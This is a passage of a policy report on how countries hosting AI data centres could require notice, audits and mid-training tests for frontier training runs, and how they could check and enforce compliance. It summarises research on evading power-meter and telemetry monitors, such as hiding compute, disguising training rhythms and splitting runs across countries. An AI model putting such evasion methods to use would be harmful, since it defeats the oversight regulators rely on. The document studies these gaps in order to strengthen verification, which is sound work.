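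**During operation.** A working 100 MW site can earn nearly $200 million a month, so an interruption would hurt its owner immediately. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts to oil-producing countries and suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI capacity would give a government influence, if it could credibly threaten to take that capacity offline. Nusajaya alone has about 3% of the IT power at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. But shutting it down would also cut off innocent tenants and frighten companies that had approval to build in Johor but had not started.

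The chips weaken the host's position over time. If they cost $3 billion and last four years, they lose about $63 million in value each month, whether or not anyone uses them. An owner therefore wants to settle a dispute quickly, which helps the host at first. But the owner can also ship the chips elsewhere if it has another building ready and any export licence it needs. Brookings notes that individual H100s are portable enough to smuggle, while some larger designs are much harder to steal.

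Even an owner that leaves its chips in place will have to replace them after a few years, and it can then install the new ones in another country. This reopens negotiation over 80% of the original investment, which doesn't happen with a mine. The host keeps some bargaining power because the old building already has a grid connection, which may be worth even more if power is still scarce. The host's influence would rise and fall with each generation of chips instead of growing steadily as Vernon's theory suggests.

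Whether the developer rents or owns the site matters even more. At a leased site, the operator has sunk money into the building, while the developer may have committed only to a few years' rent. A threat to the building is therefore more serious for operators such as DayOne or Firmus than for the companies that train models. The operator may pass the pressure on to its tenants, but the largest of them are the customers whose loss would hurt it most.

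A tenant that objects to a condition on training can train elsewhere without breaking its lease. OpenAI, for example, could agree to announce every large training run at its two Malaysian sites, then use those sites only to answer customers' questions and train its models in Texas.

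## How a safety condition could be written, checked and enforced

A host state would have to write safety conditions for developers, check compliance and penalise breaches. Laws in three American states already impose most of the necessary duties, but they regulate the developer as a company, so a host would need to tie the duties to a training run on its territory.

### A sample condition

The draft below assumes that the host's legislature has passed a law that authorises it and binds the developer as well as the operator.

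1. The condition applies to every site that can draw 10 MW or more. It covers a training run if the developer will use more than 10^25 operations in the host state and the finished model will have taken more than 10^26 in total, wherever the rest of the work took place.
2. At least 30 days before the run, the developer tells the host's AI office who it is, where and when it will train, and how much compute it expects to use. It attaches its published safety framework, a risk assessment of the planned model and an independent audit from the past year. The run may start after 30 days unless the office finds that something is missing.
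3. During the run, the developer reports any critical safety incident within 72 hours. Once it has used half the planned compute, it lets an approved safety institute test a saved copy of the model.
4. The operator records each customer's name, the location of its machines and the chip-hours it uses, and meters every hall of 10 MW or more separately. Inspectors may check the records, meters and machines.
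5. The host fines a company for a late or false report. If a developer refuses a test, the operator must suspend the run. If the operator doesn't, the host cuts the power to that hall.

The 10^26 figure comes from an Illinois law that, according to Cooley (2026), covers models trained with more than that many operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The sample has no revenue test, so it would also cover a well-funded company that has no product yet.

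A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to publish one. In Illinois, the framework must cover the protection of unreleased models, and the developer must review it every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must also summarise its risk assessments, but only by the time it deploys a model, whereas the sample condition would require an assessment before training starts.

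New York comes closest to a host-state condition. From January 2027, a large developer must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement identifies the company and, if privately held, its owners, but does not give notice of a particular training run. The best precedent for such a notice is a US executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the order showed such reporting to be workable, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to deceive.

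The 72-hour deadline also comes from New York. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that California allows 15 days. That would be a sixth of a 90-day training run. According to IRMI, New York's reports must give the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. Internal use matters here because a model still in training has no outside users.

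Only Illinois requires independent audits, starting in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the result within 30 days (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The annual audits check whether the developer meets the law's requirements for its framework. They don't have to coincide with a training run, so a developer could pass one in January and start training a much more dangerous model in March.

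The sample therefore adds a test halfway through training. At that point the developer still needs the host's electricity, whereas it could copy a finished model abroad within minutes. But a half-trained model may lack abilities that the finished one will have, so a good result would be only partly reassuring.

### How much computing a megawatt allows

A host can work out from a site's power supply roughly how large a training run could take place there. Suppose a site draws 10 MW and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site can then run about 7,100 chips. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the run uses 40% of that speed, the total over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) is:

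7,100 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 operations

This is more than twice the 10^25 at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A 100 MW site could perform ten times as much, which also exceeds the American threshold.

Those assumptions fit chips from about 2023. For newer chips, the table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the Nusajaya site in Johor as a guide, which are 1.16×10^21 operations a second at 8-bit precision from 473 MW of IT power. The table adds 30% to that power for cooling and other overheads, and keeps the assumptions of 40% utilisation and 90 days.

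| Chips and number format | 10 MW site | 100 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from about 2023, 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Nusajaya's mix of chips, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Nusajaya's mix of chips, 8-bit | 5.9 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^26 |

With 8-bit numbers, a site of about 17 MW could reach 10^26 operations in 90 days, and a 10 MW site could do so in five months. The sample's 10 MW limit therefore leaves some margin, but only until chips improve.

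The calculation is useful for ruling out small sites. A 1 MW data centre can't train a frontier model by itself in any useful time, so the host can leave it alone. For a large site, the calculation shows only what the machines could have done.

Metering a large site's electricity use is not enough to rule out undeclared work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked how much of this work an operator could hide from an accurate power meter. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The operator can therefore do its declared work with less energy and use the energy it saves for something else.

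Their measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips suggest that the hidden work could, at worst, equal 116% of the machine's maximum output in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule they designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. The most an operator could hide fell to 5.9% when the inspector could rerun the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions applied.

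A 10 MW site with modern chips could perform 7.3×10^25 operations in 90 days at full speed. If those percentages held there, an operator could hide 3×10^25 operations by the 41% method, three times the sample's local threshold. The strictest checks would reduce that to about 4×10^24, well below the threshold. At a 100 MW site, an operator could hide a run above the threshold even under the strictest checks.

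### Recognising training from its rhythm

Power use can also show what kind of work a site is doing. Hour by hour, training looks like a steady industrial load, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review of the effects on power systems. Within each hour, however, the site's power rises and falls in a regular rhythm, usually about once a second, because the chips pause to exchange results. Inference has no such rhythm because requests arrive at random.

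*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that uses a method from sonar to follow this rhythm even when it drifts. The detector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, so an ordinary billing meter, which usually records consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, would be too slow. In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, and wrongly flagged 1% of the five-minute periods without training.

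With a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, the detector would wrongly flag a compliant site about three times a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. The researchers combined the evidence from many periods, which reduced false alarms to roughly one in a thousand site-days.

They also tried eight ways of hiding a run. The most effective was to vary the amount of work in each step. In its strongest form, this hid 73% of the five-minute periods, but the detector still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In a test on a very small model, this method also increased the compute needed to get the same result by 93%. If that held for a frontier model, few companies would disguise a run to avoid filling in a form.

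A large battery might be a cheaper disguise, since it could absorb the rises and falls in power use before they reach the meter. Companies may install such batteries anyway to protect the grid. An inspector could put a second meter between the battery and the computers.

The detector finds a rhythm in power use, not training itself, so large batches of inference might trigger it. The bigger problem is that all the power data were simulated, because measurements from whole data centres are mostly secret. A host could install suitable meters now, but it would be unwise to fine anyone based on their readings until researchers have tested the method at real sites.

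### Registers and customer records

Norway has required data-centre operators to register since January 2025. *Forskrift om datasenter* (2024), a regulation from the country's digitalisation ministry (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet), requires operators to state where their data centres are, which services they offer and how much power they have subscribed to, and to report changes within two weeks. The threshold is 0.5 MW, and the rules also cover companies that run a larger data centre only for their own use, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed Changes to the Norwegian Data Center Regulation* (2025).

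The form also asks what share of the power will go to cryptocurrency mining. Norway could easily add a question about AI training, though the answer would be harder to check than one about mining because AI chips have many other uses. Chambers stresses that an operator can start work as soon as it has registered, so the government can use the register to see where to look, but registration doesn't give it a chance to object.

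Since July 2026, Norwegian operators have also had to keep up-to-date records of their customers' names, contact details and equipment locations. CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026) reports that the communications regulator, the security services and the police can demand these records under certain conditions, mainly to protect national security or deal with crime. The Norwegian Government's *An industry that contributes to a more secure and prepared Norway* explains the motive, which was unrelated to AI safety: foreign states had rented servers in the country while posing as legitimate businesses.

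These rules are already in force, so they are the most ready part of the sample's checking system. But they may reveal only the first customer in a chain. If a cloud company rents a hall and a developer rents the cloud company's machines, the building's owner may know nothing about the developer.

The cloud company knows much more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between developers and governments, much as banks do in preventing money laundering. They would protect the models on their machines, keep records, check what customers say about their work and cut off those who break the rules. They already collect much of the necessary information for billing, including who the customer is and how many chips it used for how long.

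From this, a provider can estimate the compute a customer has used and can probably tell large-scale training from inference. Ansari cites a classifier that identified training with 95% accuracy, though nobody was trying to fool it. Unless the provider looks at the customer's code and data, it can't see which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. It could therefore confirm that a developer had used 3×10^25 operations, but it couldn't vouch for the developer's risk assessment.

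Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse to supply the machines for a large run until the developer proves it has notified the government. This would suit a host state well, because the provider would have a reason to ask before the run began. It works less well when the provider and the developer are the same company, as at Meta's Prometheus, because the records then come from the company under inspection and the host needs its own evidence.

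### Inspectors, witnesses and sensors

An inspector on site can count the chips, identify their type and see how the operator has connected them. These details give a better estimate of the site's computing capacity than its power supply does. An inspector can also see whether a hall registered for web hosting is full of AI chips, but a visit reveals little about what the machines did earlier. Any government with a legal right of entry could start inspections immediately.

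A host state may learn more from people than from machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with AI rules. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work. The other three use features built into chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but can't say how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A host state also faces the difficulty that staff at the site replace broken parts and maintain the cooling, while the researchers who know what the model can do may work in California.

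Several teams have tried to detect training from chip readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as temperature, power and memory use, which don't expose the customer's data. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the most effective attempts to disguise training. The classifier also flagged about 3% of harmless jobs, which a site would then have to explain.

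A tenant can't easily alter these readings, but an operator that controls the machines could fake them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping their own probe around the power cable of an H200 chip. They distinguished training from inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%, and an improved detector caught at least 98% of the disguised runs. However, the experiment covered only one chip, and the method needs an inspector's equipment inside the server.

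None of this shows whether a developer trained the model it declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an inspector could check this by repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, though it does not treat this as a substitute for other checks. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would preserve evidence by recording traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but so far the gateway is only a schematic design. Counters built into chips are further away. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

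For now, a host would rely mostly on records, visits and declarations. These would not stop a company determined to cheat, but they would probably be enough for one that wants to stay on good terms with the host and might otherwise forget an inconvenient duty.

### Cases that would test the condition

An operator that owns only the building may not know what its tenants compute. Punishing it for a run it couldn't see would be unfair, and asking it for details would be pointless. The sample makes the operator responsible for things it can know: who its customers are, where their machines stand and how much power each hall uses. The operator could also require every tenant to sign a declaration and to demand the same from anyone they rent the machines to. If a developer lied, the developer would be liable, not the operator.

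A run divided between countries is harder to cover. The sample condition counts operations across the whole run, so a developer that spread 5×10^26 operations equally over ten countries would use 5×10^25 in each and would have to notify any of them that had adopted the condition. It would need more than 50 countries to get under the local threshold. A run of just over 10^26 operations could avoid notification with 11.

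If a training run were split across sites, the host would also have to know that the other parts existed. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that new training methods, which exchange data less often, make it easier to divide a run among cloud providers to avoid a threshold. A provider might notice unusual traffic to another site, but would struggle to interpret it unless providers shared information. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that thresholds work only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters. If developers could train such models on many small clusters, governments would have to monitor those too, which would be more intrusive.

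For sites that claim to do only inference, a host could limit the data flowing in and out of each group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. The chips could still answer users' questions in text but couldn't efficiently take part in a larger training run. A company would dislike this limit because it would make the machines harder to use for anything else.

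Training and inference often share a site. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand* (2026) models a common arrangement in which customers' requests get the chips first and other jobs use whatever is left. If a 100 MW site gave an average of 20% of its capacity to a training run for 90 days, the run would use almost 6×10^25 operations at 16-bit precision, nearly six times the local threshold. The site would still look mainly like an inference centre. A power meter might detect the training but wouldn't show its size, so the operator's or cloud company's chip-hour records would be more useful.

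The law would also have to define training carefully. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, so much of the computing goes into producing answers. A developer could call that part inference and report only a fraction of the run's computing. The condition should count all the computing that produces the material the model learns from.

The same definition also covers a model made elsewhere and improved locally. Suppose a developer trains a model in Texas with 5×10^26 operations, then uses another 2×10^25 in Johor for reinforcement learning. The total meets one of the sample's thresholds and the local work meets the other, so the developer must give notice in Johor. A large site could do the local work within a week, so the notice has to come beforehand.

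The threshold would miss smaller changes to a model. A company could use 10^23 operations to remove a model's safeguards and stay far below it. A threshold low enough to catch this would also cover a great many ordinary jobs, because a 10 MW site can perform 10^23 operations in about four hours with 8-bit numbers. A host worried about such changes would do better to regulate what people do with models than to look for every short training run.

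### Secrets and model weights

Every check gives someone more information about the developer. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. If a host demanded a copy for its own tests, a badly protected government computer could become the easiest place to steal it from. A notice of a training run is less dangerous, but a rival would find the run's size and starting date useful.

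Sensors could also expose confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical measurements to recover the design and even the weights of AI models, and to reconstruct users' text. A probe that samples 10 million times a second might therefore collect more than an inspector needs. A facility meter that takes a few readings a second is safer, though it reveals less about individual machines.

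Sastry and colleagues recommend limiting such oversight to industrial-scale computing and using methods that protect privacy. Under the sample condition, the institute's testers could send questions to the model while it stayed on the developer's machines. The host state would receive the result without holding the model's weights. The developer could publish a redacted version of its documents, as developers can in Illinois, where they must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

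Some safety tests need deeper access, for example to examine what happens inside the model. The tester could run these at the developer's site, under supervision. This would be slower and would give the developer some control over the test, but it is better than sending the weights to every country that hosts part of a run.

A host can also improve security directly. Heim and colleagues think that cloud companies' usual protections are adequate to stop opportunistic attackers but not well-resourced experts. Since the model's weights must be on the machines during training, the host could require stronger locks, staff checks and network protection at sites with a declared large training run. Developers want their models protected too, so they would probably resist this less than any other part of the condition.

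### Fines, suspensions and power cuts

Norway can fine a data-centre company up to 5% of its annual turnover for breaking its rules. The table applies that rate to a 100 MW site that earns about $200 million a month, as in the Carnegie model, and rents 30 MW to one developer. It assumes that the site's income is proportional to the power in use.

| Sanction | Who bears it | Approximate loss of income or fine |
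|---|---|---|
| Largest fine at Norway's rate | The operator | $120 million |
| Suspending the developer for a month | The developer, and the operator if the rent stops | Up to $60 million |
| Cutting power to the developer's hall for a month | The same, and anyone else in the hall | Up to $60 million |
| Disconnecting the whole site for a month | The operator and every tenant | $200 million |

A fine is easy to adjust, so it suits late notices and careless mistakes. Whichever company was at fault should pay it. A fine capped at 5% of turnover could reach $1 billion for a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, which is enough for the developer to take seriously. It would be hard to collect from a foreign company that owns nothing in the country, but the host could forbid operators to serve the developer until it paid.

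Suspending a developer's cloud account interrupts the run itself. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible, because cloud companies already cut off customers' accounts. Stopping one model while the customer's other work continues is not yet possible without access to the customer's code or data. A suspended developer would therefore lose all its machines at that provider, including any that serve the public. But a developer with spare machines in another country could continue the run there, so suspension is a strong threat mainly to developers without such machines.

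As a last resort, the host can reduce a site's power supply. Ireland's authority to reduce a site's import capacity makes sense because the operator is responsible for any shortfall in renewable energy and can choose which machines to turn off. But if the host took 30 MW from a shared site because its largest tenant broke a safety condition, the operator might keep that tenant running and turn off several smaller ones.

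Few people would believe a threat to disconnect an entire site that also served banks and hospitals. Norway has been cautious about taking away grid capacity, even in matters of national security. CMS reports that Norway's government can now move an important customer to the front of the queue for capacity, and others may lose capacity they had reserved. But it can't use this power to take away capacity that a connected customer has already started using.

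The sample tries to make the threat believable by requiring a separate meter for each large hall. The law should also require a separate switch for each, so that the host could cut the power to one developer's machines and leave everyone else's running. This would work at a site like Nusajaya only if the operator kept large tenants apart. It would fail where a cloud company mixed many customers on the same machines, and the host would then have to rely on the company to suspend the right account.

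### Who would do the work

A small host might receive only a few notices a year, because few companies can afford a run above 10^26 operations. A small team of officials could check the documents, compare them with the register and arrange visits. The team would need an engineer who understood data centres and a lawyer who could deal with very large companies. Developers could pay for this. New York will charge large developers a share of its regulator's costs, and Norway can make an operator pay for an independent security audit.

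A small country would struggle to test a frontier model itself, because specialists are scarce and developers offer salaries that it would find hard to match. It could instead accept an audit that the developer had already commissioned for Illinois, which would add almost nothing to the developer's costs. It could also recognise another government's rules. New York's law allows something similar, according to Davis Polk, by letting the state's new AI office approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents.

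The UK's AI Security Institute is an obvious choice to run the test during training because it already evaluates models before their release. But it does so by agreement with developers, and those agreements might prevent it from sharing its findings. It also has no duty to help host states such as Ireland or Malaysia. A host would need a contract with the institute that set out who could see the results and how quickly it would test. The condition should also let a training run continue if the institute had no staff available.

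## What other governments and rival hosts can do in response

A host state that adopted the sample condition would add to the rules the United States already applies to foreign data centres through their chips. Washington could tighten those rules if it objected to the condition. Rival hosts could offer developers sites without such a condition, and investors might claim compensation under a treaty.

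### US rules on chips in foreign data centres

American companies design almost all leading AI chips, and US export law still applies to a chip after its first sale. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence to ship a chip abroad, send it on to a third country or pass it to another company in the same country.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could often rent one. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company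 with a Chinese parent, wherever it was located. But such a company could still use chips owned by a data centre in Johor.

A rule that took effect on 19 November closed much of this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre anywhere will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes.

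An Nvidia H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts for about 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw roughly 1 MW, a tenth of the sample condition's 10 MW. The 36,000 newer chips that ByteDance is reportedly installing in Malaysia would exceed the threshold about a hundredfold.

The rule counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system. It also applies if a site takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Sites that already served such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know both who its customer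 is and what the customer is computing.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks companies there are more likely to divert them. It exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States, subject to monthly reports.

| Host | Licence to import advanced AI chips, late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ireland | Not needed by most companies |
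| Malaysia and Singapore | Needed, except by US-headquartered companies |
| United Arab Emirates | Needed, except by approved recipients |
| Saudi Arabia | Needed |

These duties fall on exporters and data-centre companies, but host governments face pressure too. Stan reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could restrict imports from them or add new licence requirements.

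Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's purpose as making it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. The rule restricts who can train a model but doesn't regulate how carefully they do it, so an American developer could train in Johor without assessing any risks and still comply.

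The rule could still help a host with its own checks. Operators must investigate who owns their customers and work out how much computing each one receives, and the sample condition requires much the same records. A host could require a copy without adding much to an operator's costs.

### What the Gulf states accepted

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have accepted the most extensive known conditions on foreign AI data centres. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes an early version from April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42. After taking advice from the US and Emirati governments, the two companies signed an agreement to obey US export law and prevent others from obtaining the technology. Microsoft said G42 would also check its customers and exclude Chinese ones. A joint committee was to review compliance every quarter, and a breach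 could lead to financial penalties and arbitration in London.

In May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a 5,000 MW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The National (2025) reported an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that the campus could hold up to 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. That would give it roughly ten times the computing capacity of Nusajaya, Johor's largest AI site. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), only large American cloud companies and other approved providers would be able to use this capacity. The US commerce secretary said American companies would operate the data centres.

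The UAE's ambassador in Washington promised physical and digital protection, regular audits, third-party checks and "active oversight by both nations' governments" (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). Chavez expected chip licences for both Gulf countries to ban Chinese technology and staff, require activity logs and audits, and give the United States a right of inspection.

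The Emirates reportedly stood to receive up to 500,000 advanced chips a year under a preliminary agreement. The Emirati company G42 would run a fifth of them, and American companies would run the rest.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, for G42 and the same number for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute (2026) has since urged the department to make these requirements public.

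Saudi Arabia also had to give the US government formal assurances, according to a document that Alper and Nellis described for Reuters in March 2026. Saudi Arabia's Humain has since expanded its deal with Nvidia, and The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported in October that 50 MW of the planned 84 MW was for an unnamed American customer.

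The United States eased its chip export rules for the Emirates in July 2026, but the approval for Emirati companies is temporary. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, receive advanced chips without a licence. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have the same right only until 6 April 2027. To keep it, they must become US companies by then or ask the US Bureau of Industry and Security for a new approval.

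The Gulf agreements are good evidence that a foreign data centre can accept audits, customer checks and reporting duties and still attract leading developers. An auditor who already had access to the site could also check that a developer had given notice of a large training run. But the United States set these terms as the supplier of the chips. The published terms address theft, smuggling and Chinese access, and none requires a developer to test a model.

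The Emirates had more to bargain with than almost any other host, including cheap energy, fast construction and a lot of money to invest in the United States. They used it to get chips. There is no public sign that they asked for safety measures, so the agreements don't show whether Washington would have refused them.

### Conflicting orders from home and host

American analysts have worried about host states' power for some time. In late 2024, Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that a country housing AI computing gains influence over safety rules and over who may use the chips. Brookings adds that a host's laws may let it compel companies to disclose data or change how they operate.

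The United States can respond by passing laws that reach data stored in a host state, as it did after a dispute with Microsoft. In 2013, American prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in a Dublin data centre. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the warrant didn't reach data abroad. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. A provider can object in some cases where obeying would break another country's law, but not merely because the data is stored abroad.

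Irish and American law would conflict over AI safety only if one required something that the other prohibited. For example, Ireland might require a developer to send an unreleased model to an Irish laboratory for testing. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added export controls on the weights of some advanced models, so the developer might have needed an American licence for certain destinations. The American government never enforced that framework, and the November 2026 rule removed its category for model weights. However, the government can still restrict particular models, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

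The sample condition reduces this risk because the weights never leave the developer's machines. The US government might still object to foreign testers learning what an unreleased model could do, especially if it had military uses.

A company that receives incompatible orders will usually obey the government that can hurt it more. After the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU prohibited European companies from complying with them. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway, because it depended on American banks and investors. An American developer with most of its staff, chips and customers at home would probably abandon a site in Ireland or Malaysia rather than defy the US government.

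The US government may be able to put pressure on a host state without issuing an order. Data-centre owners replace their chips every few years, and Washington can delay the next shipment wherever an export licence is required. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. Canada had dropped its digital services tax two months earlier, after Trump broke off trade talks.

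Malaysia is more exposed to such a threat than Ireland, because its data centres now need licences for many of their chips, and because Ireland negotiates on trade as part of the EU. Washington can therefore more easily punish Malaysia, which is the more likely of the two to attract frontier training.

### Tax breaks, fast permits and foreign law on local soil

Some hosts compete by reducing what they ask of companies. Brookings lists plentiful energy, simpler permits, quick access to power and large subsidies among the attractions. India's February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell worldwide from Indian data centres. A host that demanded costly safety measures would be competing with offers like this.

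An incentive can also include conditions. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed "special compute zones" in the United States, where companies would get faster permits if they strengthened security. President Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure would have required companies that leased federal land for data centres to meet security standards and cooperate in evaluating the risks of models developed there. The order came very close to attaching a safety condition to land, but President Trump revoked it six months later and offered faster permits without that requirement.

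Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would let foreign law govern data in Saudi data centres, under one of three arrangements. This would be a more valuable concession than giving up tax revenue. The country's communications regulator published the draft for comment in April 2025.

| Type of hub | Who uses it | How foreign law would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | An agreement between the two states protects the site much like an embassy |
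| Extended | Customers of an approved operator | The operator follows the law of a partner country, under an agreement with that country |
| Virtual | Customers of a cloud or data-centre provider in Saudi Arabia | The law of a foreign country that Saudi Arabia has approved governs the customers' content |

Smaller versions already exist. Since 2017, Estonia has had an agreement to keep copies of important government data in Luxembourg, in a server room with legal protection similar to an embassy's. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign cloud customers' data remain under their own country's law.

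If an American developer trained a model in a virtual hub under US law, Saudi Arabia would have little basis for demanding a risk assessment of it. Saudi Arabia would still control the building and its electricity, but the promise of foreign law would lose much of its value if officials used those powers to gain access to the content.

An extended hub would require the two states to negotiate an agreement, which could include advance notice of training runs and a shared right to test models. The foreign country would then help enforce the condition instead of opposing it. But the draft is meant to attract foreign customers, so Saudi Arabia would probably add such terms only if its partner wanted them.

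The objection that rival hosts will undercut a safety condition is weaker when the condition costs developers less. A rival host would gain little by waiving a $10 million audit, but it could gain a good deal by promising never to suspend a training run.

### What trade and investment treaties allow

World Trade Organization members have agreed not to favour one foreign country's service suppliers over another's. In the sectors they have opened to competition, they must also treat foreign suppliers no worse than their own. A safety condition on every training run above 10^26 operations would apply equally to all companies, even if nearly all the companies affected were American or Chinese.

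A host would find it much harder to defend an exemption for a local developer, or a rule that covered only Chinese companies, which it might adopt to please the United States. The treaty has exceptions for protecting human life and essential security, but the host might have to show that a less restrictive measure would not have worked.

A host whose condition another country considers unfair is more likely to face tariffs or delayed chip licences from that country than a binding WTO ruling. The WTO's appeal body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses a case can often block the result by appealing.

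Another trade agreement, the CPTPP, includes Malaysia, Singapore, Japan, the UK and other countries. It limits governments' power to demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of selling or using it. Lawyers could argue about whether a model's weights count as source code, or whether an unreleased model is mass-market software. A host can avoid both arguments by asking for test results instead of the weights.

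Investment treaties create a different risk because companies can use them to sue a government directly before an international tribunal. In 2009, the Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed about €1.4 billion from Germany's national government after the city of Hamburg limited how much river water the company's new coal plant could use for cooling. The two sides settled, and the city issued a less restrictive water permit.

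Tribunals look closely at what the government promised before the company invested. Spain lost many cases after it cut payments to solar plants that investors had already built. But in *Charanne v Spain* (2016), a tribunal rejected a claim over some earlier cuts because Spain had made no specific promise to freeze its rules. In *Methanex v United States* (2005), a Canadian company lost its challenge to California's ban on a fuel additive. The tribunal said a fair and non-discriminatory rule for a public purpose would not normally require compensation, unless the government had assured the investor that it would not regulate.

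American companies can't bring such claims directly against Ireland or Malaysia, because the United States has no treaty with either that allows them. An operator from a third country may be able to. For example, DayOne, which is based in Singapore, could probably invoke the CPTPP or a Southeast Asian investment agreement against Malaysia.

A host can reduce these risks considerably by passing a general safety law before companies commit their money. The law should apply the same thresholds to local and foreign companies, require officials to explain their decisions, and allow appeals. It can also specify when officials will review the thresholds, so that later changes are less of a surprise. Existing sites should have time to comply and could start with reporting duties.

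The host should also exclude AI safety rules from any "stabilisation clause" it offers in an incentive agreement to win a data centre. Such a clause guarantees that new laws won't affect a project, or that the government will compensate the investor if they do. Without this exclusion, the officials who attract the investment could make AI safety rules too expensive for a later government to adopt.

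### Could hosts act together?

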